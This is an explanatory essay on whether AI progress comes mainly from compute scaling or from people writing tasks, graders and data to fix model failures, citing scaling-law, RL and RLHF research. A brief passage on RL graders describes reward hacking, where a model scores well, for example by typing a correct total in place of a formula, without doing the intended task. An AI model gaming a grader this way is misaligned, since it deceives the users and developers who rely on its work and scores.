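# What drives AI progress: computing power and a fixed training recipe, or people finding and fixing failures

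## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for several reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Researchers invent better training methods, and a large workforce looks for things the systems do badly and prepares training material to correct them. Forecasters disagree about which of these matters most. The answer affects how fast AI will advance and whether a shortage of chips or of skilled people would slow it more.

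One side holds that AI progress comes mostly from computing power, and that developers can leave the training method much as it is. The other holds that progress depends on people who keep finding failures and fixing them. Comparing these claims requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and where people are involved.

### How developers make a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means adjusting its weights. Suppose a developer wants a model that can fill in a spreadsheet. A user gives it a workbook of raw sales figures and asks for a table of revenue by region.

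In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has processed formulas in manuals, forum posts and program code, and it can plausibly complete a half-written formula. But it has had almost no practice at the job itself, which involves opening the workbook, finding the right columns, making an edit and checking the result.

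Post-training supplies that practice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, which here might be full records of someone solving spreadsheet problems. Developers also collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it to give the kind people prefer. Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining takes a lot of computing power, while post-training takes a moderate amount but a lot of human labour, although artificially generated data is reducing that labour.

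Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an RL environment as a simulated workplace, such as a copy of Excel, together with the actions the model can take there. A task is an instruction, such as to build a pivot table of revenue by region, plus a grader that scores the attempt, in this case by comparing the output with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

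*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model on 5,928 tasks derived from threads on an Excel help forum. Each task contained an instruction, one or more starting workbooks and a finished reference workbook. The grader opened the model's edited workbook in Excel, recalculated it and compared the relevant cells with the reference. A full match scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The training algorithm then compared several attempts at the same task and made the steps in the successful ones more likely. This comparison gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce when all the attempts succeed or all fail, so task writers aim for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

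Graders can also reward the wrong thing. One that checks only the values in cells would give full marks to a model that typed in the right total when the user wanted a formula that updates. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to it as the most important quality of a task.

A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers use to measure a model rather than to train it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), for example, has 321 expert-annotated tasks in which a system must build, debug or chart workbooks with many linked sheets. A developer could also train on these tasks, but the score would then be a much weaker measure of how the model handles spreadsheets it has not seen.

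### What is fixed in a fixed recipe

A training recipe consists of an architecture (the layout of the network), an objective (the quantity that training improves), an optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and a sequence of stages. Some writers call it a schema. People who say the recipe is fixed usually mean that this outline stays the same while the model gets bigger.

Even the outline of the training recipe changes occasionally. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) called pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL from human ratings the "stable and proven recipe" of the preceding years. In 2025 developers added a major stage, RL on tasks with checkable answers. Many have since added another, called midtraining, between pretraining and post-training.

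The details within this outline change far more than the outline itself. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the data used in a midtraining stage at the chip company NVIDIA. About 41% of the training text was changes to software and the discussion around them, 20% was whole code repositories, 20% was repeated pretraining data, and 10% was records of AI agents at work. The team chose those shares and wrote the filters. For most programming languages, it kept a repository only if at least a fifth of the code files were linked to one another. Another team could use the same stages and optimizer but change all of these numbers.

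In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that developers hardly have to choose data for pretraining because they need all of it. In RL, he said, they must decide what to train on, and company teams keep producing new environments to add to the mix. The difference is a little smaller than Sutskever suggests, since developers also filter pretraining data heavily, but they still make most of these choices in RL.

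A fixed recipe keeps the same architecture, objective, optimizer and training stages, while data and tasks may vary. This loose definition makes it harder to credit progress to compute and a fixed recipe, because changing the data can involve a great deal of human work.

### Where people's work enters

People contribute to the spreadsheet model in at least four ways. Researchers invent methods, such as the procedure that compares several attempts at one task. Other staff select data, as the NVIDIA team did. Engineers and subject experts write tasks and graders. Once the model is in use, people steer it by giving it instructions and tools and correcting it as it works.

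A failure that Chi and colleagues describe shows how the last two differ. In one task, the model had to delete every column whose heading contained a certain word. It wrote a short program that checked the columns from left to right and deleted each match immediately. Each deletion shifted the columns to its right one place left, so the program skipped columns or deleted the wrong ones. The researchers' remedy was a ready-made tool for deleting columns. They could instead have written a few hundred column-deletion tasks and trained the model on them.

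Their scores separate the gains from better instructions and tools from the gain from training. The untrained model solved 12.0% of the tasks in an earlier spreadsheet benchmark. Better working instructions raised that to 15.6%, and a fuller set of tools raised it to 19.3%, without any change to the model's weights. RL then raised it to 23.4%. This split comes from one small model and would differ elsewhere. Still, a user who sees only the finished product cannot tell which part of an improvement came from training.

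Human refinement means the repeated cycle in which people observe a model's failures, build data, tasks or graders that target them, retrain the model, and check it again. Writing tasks and graders is the core of this work, and selecting data counts when it targets a known weakness. The term excludes inventing general methods, and it excludes steering a finished system unless the developer feeds the failures seen in use back into training. Much of the remaining human work is engineering, under which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training run. It treats research as a separate category.

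Inventing new methods fits neither claim well, since it neither adds compute nor repairs a particular failure. Some analysts include it in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. This measure is convenient for forecasting, but it counts part of the human contribution as compute.

### Brittle behaviour

The failures that refinement targets are often cases of brittleness, where a model performs well on familiar inputs but fails under small or unfamiliar changes. For example, a model is brittle if it classifies the rows of a table well but gives a different answer when someone reorders the columns. A model that cannot classify the rows at all is weak rather than brittle.

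*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) measured this on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna but not the large developers' flagship models. In one task, a model reads a row about a blood donor, with four numbers under four headings, and assigns the row to a class. The researchers then sent the same row again in another format, such as a list or sentences, or with the columns in another order. Changing the format altered 12–21% of the models' classifications, and shuffling or reversing the columns altered 15–23%. For the openly available models, changing the format altered about ten times as many answers as sending the same request twice.

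Overall accuracy changed much less, by under a point for some models and by up to 7 points for others. Most flips were on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would therefore miss most of this brittleness, and someone has to look for it.

### Strong and weak forms of the two claims

The strong form of the compute claim is that, with broad data and a recipe already known in outline, a large enough computer will give models almost every ability of interest, and later human work will mostly bring out abilities they already have. On this view, a big enough model would delete columns correctly even if nobody had ever written a task about columns.

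Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In his admittedly simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a predictor on a very large dataset, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to elicit its latent capabilities. He would track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. But according to Mint's *Explained*, he also acknowledges that perplexity has drawbacks, including that it does not capture step-by-step reasoning, which adds a great deal of capability without improving perplexity at all. Because of that concession, his account stops short of the strong form.

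Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Patel another version in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). His "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. They are raw compute, data quantity, data quality and breadth, training length, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two factors related to numerical stability. Because the list includes data quality, someone could accept the hypothesis and still employ thousands of people to improve the data.

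The weak compute claim is only that compute is the input that limits the pace of AI progress today. If so, doubling a developer's chips would speed up progress more than doubling its staff of task writers, but this does not imply that the task writers are dispensable.

The strong human-refinement claim is that finding and fixing failures is nearly enough to drive AI progress. Under this claim, enough well-aimed tasks would produce almost any ability with roughly today's computers, while a larger computer without those tasks would yield a larger model with much the same gaps. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain that fits this claim, in which companies build environments that teach models one skill after another, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel was making a slightly different point, that such "pre-baking" would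 be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job as people do.

The weak human-refinement claim is that the supply of good tasks, graders and people to check them limits the pace of AI progress today. Barber and Denain take this position when they call the making of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", because extra compute for RL may be wasted without varied, high-quality tasks. Their argument assumes that compute is plentiful, so it is compatible with the view that compute was the scarcer input a few years ago, or will be again.

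### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about these claims tend to mix up three questions: what caused past gains, which input would add most at the margin now, and whether one input can replace another. The weak claims are about the margin, and the strong claims are mostly about replacement. The data are about past gains, and they don't directly settle either question.

A small example with invented numbers shows the answers coming apart. Let a developer own 1,000 spreadsheet tasks and a computer that can train a model on 100 of them. Assume that every task the model trains on adds one unit of skill. Skill then equals whichever is smaller, the number of tasks the computer can handle or the number of tasks that exist:

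skill = min(computer capacity, tasks)

The developer now buys a computer twelve times as large, with room for 1,200 tasks, and skill rises from 100 to 1,000. Compute caused all of that rise because nobody wrote a new task in the meantime, although there would have been no skill to raise without the old tasks.

At the margin, the answer is the opposite. A larger computer would add nothing, because the model already trains on every existing task, but a hundred new tasks would add a hundred units of skill. The developer should therefore hire task writers, and its past growth would be a poor guide to that decision.

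The numbers so far don't show whether compute could replace the writers. If only people can write usable tasks, skill stays at 1,000 however large the computer grows. But suppose a model can write them, and writing a task takes as much computing as training on it. The developer can then use 100 of its 200 spare units to write new tasks and the other 100 to train on them, which raises skill to 1,100 without hiring anyone. In that case compute has replaced people, but each new task takes twice as much computing as one written by a person.

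## The argument that computing power does most of the work

People who credit computing power with most of AI progress usually rely on four premises:

1. General methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.
2. A model's prediction error falls predictably as compute grows.
3. Lower prediction error brings broad ability.
4. Developers will keep getting more compute.

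If all four hold, a developer can expect its models to keep improving without knowing in advance what the next one will be bad at. Otherwise, someone has to find out that one has failed and address it.

### General methods and hand-built knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the historical case, reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume that computing power will stay fixed can improve a system only by building in human knowledge. This helps for a while, but then computers get much faster and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the system.

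Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recalls that most computer chess researchers were trying to exploit human understanding of the game when a program based on massive, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Expert systems are an example of the hand-built alternative. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers wrote MYCIN, which used several hundred of these rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 test, outside experts rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists. But MYCIN was limited to its rules, and every new disease or drug meant more interviews and more rules. The most ambitious attempt to overcome this limit was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat planned to write down common sense, such as the fact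 that a person can't be in two places at once, until the program could learn the rest by reading. Over the following decades, the staff entered more than 20 million statements. Cyc found some commercial and government users, but it never handled nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models now do.

Go offers the clearest comparison, because the same laboratory, DeepMind, built systems with and without human examples. Its AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions from strong human players' games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play with only the rules. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method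 for chess, shogi and Go, with 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a program whose developers had spent years tuning how it evaluated positions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

DeepMind had also redesigned the neural network between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so not all of this gain came from dropping human games. Its researchers estimated that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of the time. In a cleaner test, they trained one copy of the new network on human games and another by self-play. The copy trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play copy was beating it within 24 hours.

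This result may not extend to office work, because the rules of Go provide both a perfect simulator and a perfect grader. A program can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. A table of revenue by region provides neither, so somebody has to build the practice workbook and decide what a correct answer is.

Writing tasks and graders also differs from what Lenat did. For the model that deleted spreadsheet columns from left to right and skipped some, an expert-system engineer would have written a rule to work from right to left. A task writer supplies a workbook and the correct result, and leaves training to find a procedure that works. Sutton's history is strong evidence against the engineer's approach but much weaker evidence against the task writer's, which builds in knowledge of what success looks like but not of how to achieve it.

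Sutton has since made it harder to cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of today's language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that these models use enormous amounts of computation, but pointed out that they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge from text people wrote. He thought predicting the next word was not a real goal, because nothing in the world tells the model whether it did the right thing. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which would make language models another example of a method built on human knowledge losing out. Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error. Later models partly support Patel, since RL built on pretrained models and made them much better. But that training mostly used tasks that developers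 had chosen, which is very different from what Sutton had in mind.

### Error falls predictably with compute

Even if compute matters most in the long run, a developer deciding whether to buy a larger computer needs to know how much it will help. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, following a power law with an exponent of only about 0.05 over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%, and halving the error took about a million times the compute.

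Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures prediction error. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, E, α and β by fitting the formula to their training runs. Training takes about six operations per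 weight per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND.

The formula implied that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

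The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts and could not reproduce the fit. The original constants also called for far more data per weight than the 20 tokens Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla. The errors arose because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The refitted values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They agree with the 20-token rule, so the practical advice did not change.

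The corrected formula gives the following result when a developer starts from Chinchilla and uses ten times the compute, multiplying both the number of weights and the amount of data by √10, or about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
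| Loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Loss that remains (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total loss falls by only 2.7%, although the part that the developer can reduce falls by a third. The next tenfold increase would reduce the loss by 0.035, compared with 0.053 for this one. Whether another tenfold increase is worth paying for depends on how a small fall in loss affects the model's abilities, which the formula does not predict.

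The formula also describes a fixed recipe. Its constants apply to one architecture and one kind of data, and a team that changes either has to fit them again. Developers change both all the time, and their losses over the years are much less smooth than the curves in the papers. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

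Those who credit compute have a plausible explanation for both halves of this record. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once and caught up on compute. If that is right, slow growth in pretraining compute could explain the flat stretch, but the steep stretch owes something to research as well as to compute. Pachocki, giving OpenAI's account, also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. OpenAI has not published the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't separate the effects of research and compute.

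### Lower error brings broad ability

Predicting text well requires more than knowing which words go together. A model has to follow a proof to predict its last line, and knowing what a program does helps the model predict the program's next line. This is why many different abilities are expected to improve as the loss, a single measure of prediction error, falls.

Pachocki's evidence in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* is a history of what the company's models could do at each level of loss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, models became very strong in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 started solving open mathematical problems one after another. Nobody trained the early models specifically to reach these abilities in this order.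 Pachocki also says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. This makes the premise less useful for forecasting, because a developer can predict its next model's loss fairly well and still not know what the model will be able to do.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the jump in mathematics may have had causes other than the lower loss. In the same OpenAI data, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. That flatness could be partly an artefact of OpenAI changing how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token.

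The most detailed criticism comes from Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies to Pachocki and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what happens in RL, and he thinks this makes it a poor basis for limits on AI development. His other two objections concern such limits more than the causes of progress: a developer could easily make its loss look worse, and a cap on pretraining could push developers towards heavier RL.

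The table lists OpenAI's losses next to scores on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which both report on Kaplan's essay.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
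| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference is RL, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but their scores rose by a smaller amount, from 130 to 140.5.

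The table shows that lower loss did bring more ability. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 comes closest to isolating pretraining, because neither had the long-reasoning training of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher. RL brought still more ability without lowering loss. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

On Pachocki's account, though, RL only drew out a reasoning ability that GPT-4 already had. The disagreement is about whether RL creates abilities or only reveals existing ones. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by letting models attempt each problem many times. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds, which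 suggests that RL had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. These were fairly small open models with modest amounts of RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that scaling RL has let frontier models do tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of computing power at the time of use. They could both be right if a small amount of RL mostly draws out existing abilities and a large amount also adds new ones.

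Broad improvement may still leave specific failures. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI as a system that does well near known points and badly in the gaps between them. According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, greater scale in his model shrinks the average gap and raises average quality, but surprising failures remain, and users tend to run into them exactly where they need help. If so, compute can raise the average score indefinitely, but people would still have to find the particular contract clause or spreadsheet that the AI system gets wrong. Gans's result is theoretical, though, and how many such gaps remain in a much larger system is an empirical question.

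### Whether compute will keep growing

Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper. Developers have increased the compute they use for training much faster than its price has fallen, mainly by spending more. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 70 times as much at each step. Across leading models, training compute grew about fourfold a year.

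The usual objection is that some input will run out, and Econlib names energy and data. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote *Is AI progress slowing down?* after news reports that three leading developers were having trouble with their next models. They argued that scaling as usual had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because those models had already trained on most of the readily available text. The worry is natural, since ten times the compute needs more than three times the text in the worked example above. Narayanan and his co-authors also warned against declaring scaling dead before people had tried new ideas for extending it. This warning was the more accurate part of their forecast, as OpenAI's loss started falling quickly again in 2026.

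Later disclosures by developers make the premise look less important than it used to. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than that. A developer that had followed the fourfold trend from GPT-4 would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP within three years. By that standard, many strong models evidently came from small training runs.

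According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and RL. So a defender of the compute claim should probably base it on a developer's total compute rather than the size of the final training run. That version is harder to refute but also harder to test, since developers seldom publish how they divide their compute among these uses.

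### Compute for RL and for longer reasoning

The compute argument can explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3 because RL and long reasoning both use compute. In RL, the model uses it to attempt tasks repeatedly. In long reasoning, the model writes out its intermediate steps, and each extra token requires another pass through the network. Developers call the compute used for reasoning inference compute, and it costs money each time the model answers.

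There is evidence that these two can drive progress without better pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They write that for 18 months, OpenAI's gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are consistent with this. Progress also sped up across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

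Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google, by contrast, used less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it. Yet the model scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index in March 2025, above o1's 142.7 and not far below the 147.1 that o3 reached a few weeks later. A developer could evidently reach about the same performance with a stronger base model and relatively little RL.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that RL is a very inefficient way to use compute. Ord's evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its accuracy on a mathematics competition. When OpenAI let the model reason about 100 times as long, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When it used about 100 times as much compute for RL, accuracy rose from roughly 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many factors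 of ten for the same improvement, or 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. (Taking the 33 points literally would give a factor of about 4,000, but a longer training curve for o3 was closer to Ord's round figure.)

If this is right, RL's early success came partly from starting with so little compute. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought the leading developers were close to that point. Beyond it, most further gains would have to come from letting models reason for longer, which users would pay for on every task.

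Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. But it thought there was very little evidence for the figure of 10,000, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contained only a handful of points. How quickly models improve with compute also depends on the training method. In one set of experiments, at much lower compute than OpenAI's, models trained with a newer RL algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as those trained with an older one.

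On inference, Epoch AI answered that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI added that some of the apparent saving may come from small models that imitate larger ones and do well on benchmarks but are more brittle in general.

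Epoch AI has the stronger argument about the exact figure, which can't support strong conclusions. Ord's broader pessimism also depended on gains from pretraining having stalled, which stopped being true at OpenAI in 2026. The point about costs is harder to dismiss, because raising RL compute from almost nothing to parity with pretraining was cheap, and a developer can do it only once.

None of this settles how much of the progress came from compute and how much from people, because RL compute is useless without tasks. The charts that came with o1 showed its progress in mathematics, where people had already written many problems with known answers. A chart with compute on the horizontal axis doesn't show that work. When a developer uses ten times as much compute for RL, it will usually want more tasks too, and harder ones as the model improves. The gain then has two causes that grew together.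 To separate them, a developer would have to increase the compute while keeping the tasks the same, then expand the tasks while keeping the compute the same.

Even Epoch AI's defence of RL depends on its expectation that RL has become more efficient since o3 "in large part through better and more diverse RL tasks and environments". Someone who believes that people drive progress could quote the same words in support.

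Longer reasoning can run into a similar limit. Narayanan and colleagues studied a method in which a model keeps generating solutions until a checking program accepts one. When the checker was even slightly unreliable, performance on coding tasks often peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse, because each further attempt was another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. The quality of the checker therefore limited how much extra compute could help. For mathematics and code, people had often already written the problems and tests for other purposes. In other fields, Kourabi and Patel write, developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, which can take a lot of work.

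## The argument that people drive progress by finding and fixing failures

Those who credit people with most of AI progress argue that a bigger model makes fewer mistakes on average, but a particular mistake usually goes away only after somebody notices it, works out what the model should have done and turns that into training material. These fixes can explain most of the progress only if they bring large gains that more computing power would not have brought anyway.

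### An early success with human feedback

At the start of 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company addressed this with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to a training set of about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. The team could then repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning with the improved model.

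The result was InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, so better prompting could have closed part of the gap without further training.

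Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether other instruction data would work as well. They trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks and compared the results with a baseline trained only on the contractors' written answers. The models trained on the public collections beat this baseline 27% and 30% of the time, while InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. All of these models were trained to follow instructions, but the contractors' material was much closer to what customers asked for. This is good evidence for human refinement, since the gain depended on somebody finding out what users wanted.

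The small model wasn't necessarily more capable in general. Raters judged how well it handled customers' requests, and it still made up facts and missed false assumptions in questions. Every version also started from a pretrained GPT-3 model, so someone who credits compute could say that the contractors had only made existing abilities easier to use. The same dispute later arose over RL and reasoning.

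### Finding a failure and deciding what counts as success

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged text. Models now also edit code and operate software, so the tasks used to improve them are more like small software projects. Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, sells such tasks to AI developers. According to its *What working at Mechanize is like*, one engineer takes each task from idea to delivery in about a week. The company benefits when developers believe they need more tasks, so its description of the work is more trustworthy than its opinion of how much the work matters.

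Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion among three of its staff, gives an example of a failure. A developer asks a model to add a pop-up window with a text box to a website. The model writes one that opens, accepts text and saves it. Then a user tries to select the text by dragging the mouse to the right, and the pointer passes the edge of the window before the user releases the button. The model's code treats this as a click outside the window, so it closes the window and the text is lost.

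Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, has seen this failure often. He recommends looking for targets in what annoys you when you use a model yourself. Developers can also ask large customers what they have tried and failed to do. If customers report only that something didn't work, someone at the developer has to figure out which ability was missing.

As people fix failures, the remaining ones get rarer and harder to find. Mechanize gives models 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console. The emulators usually start games correctly but go wrong during play, because the models barely play any games when they test their work. Fixing the obvious faults still leaves some that appear once in a million frames, which human programmers learn about from users' bug reports. If failures in general follow this pattern, people have to keep looking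 for them, but each further repair helps fewer users.

Once an engineer has found the pop-up failure, they have to define correct behaviour. The window should stay open when a drag starts inside the text box and ends outside the window. It should still close when a click starts and ends outside, or a model could pass by writing a window that never closes. Deciding whether the instruction should mention text selection is harder. If it does, the task measures whether the model can follow a detailed order, which current models do very well. If it doesn't, the task measures whether the model anticipates what users will do, but the engineer has to be sure that any competent programmer would see this as part of the job.

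Some choices have no answer that suits everyone. For example, some users are happy for a coding model to put its changes straight into the main version of a project, while others want it to ask first. Training the model to satisfy the people who complained may make it more annoying for everyone else.

### Building the task and its grader

The environment for the pop-up task could be the code of a job-application site from before anyone added the pop-up, plus a browser and the tools needed to run the site. People Barber and Denain interviewed said that a coding environment often holds only one task, since setting up a code repository is fairly easy. Copying a commercial website is harder, and one researcher at an AI lab complained that many of the copies on offer are so buggy they are useless.

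The pop-up would be too small a task by itself. Mechanize prefers tasks with several sources of difficulty. It finds that new engineers tend to underestimate current models, so it advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. The task might then be to build a whole note-taking feature for recruiters, including the pop-up, that follows the conventions of the existing code.

Mechanize's graders usually combine test programs with a rubric that a language model applies. Test programs are reliable, but the instruction must specify every detail they depend on. A language model can grade unexpected solutions, but it may score the same work differently from one run to the next. Here, a test program would type some text, press the mouse button inside the box, move the pointer past the edge, release the button, and check that the window and the text were still there. Programmers rarely write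 such tests because the pointer's path depends on the page layout. The rubric could cover style, such as whether the new code follows the project's conventions.

The test program also has to find the text box. Many tests locate parts of a page by an internal label that users never see. If the instruction doesn't give that label, a model can build a good form and still fail the test. The engineer could put the label in the instruction or make the test search for the visible text beside the box.

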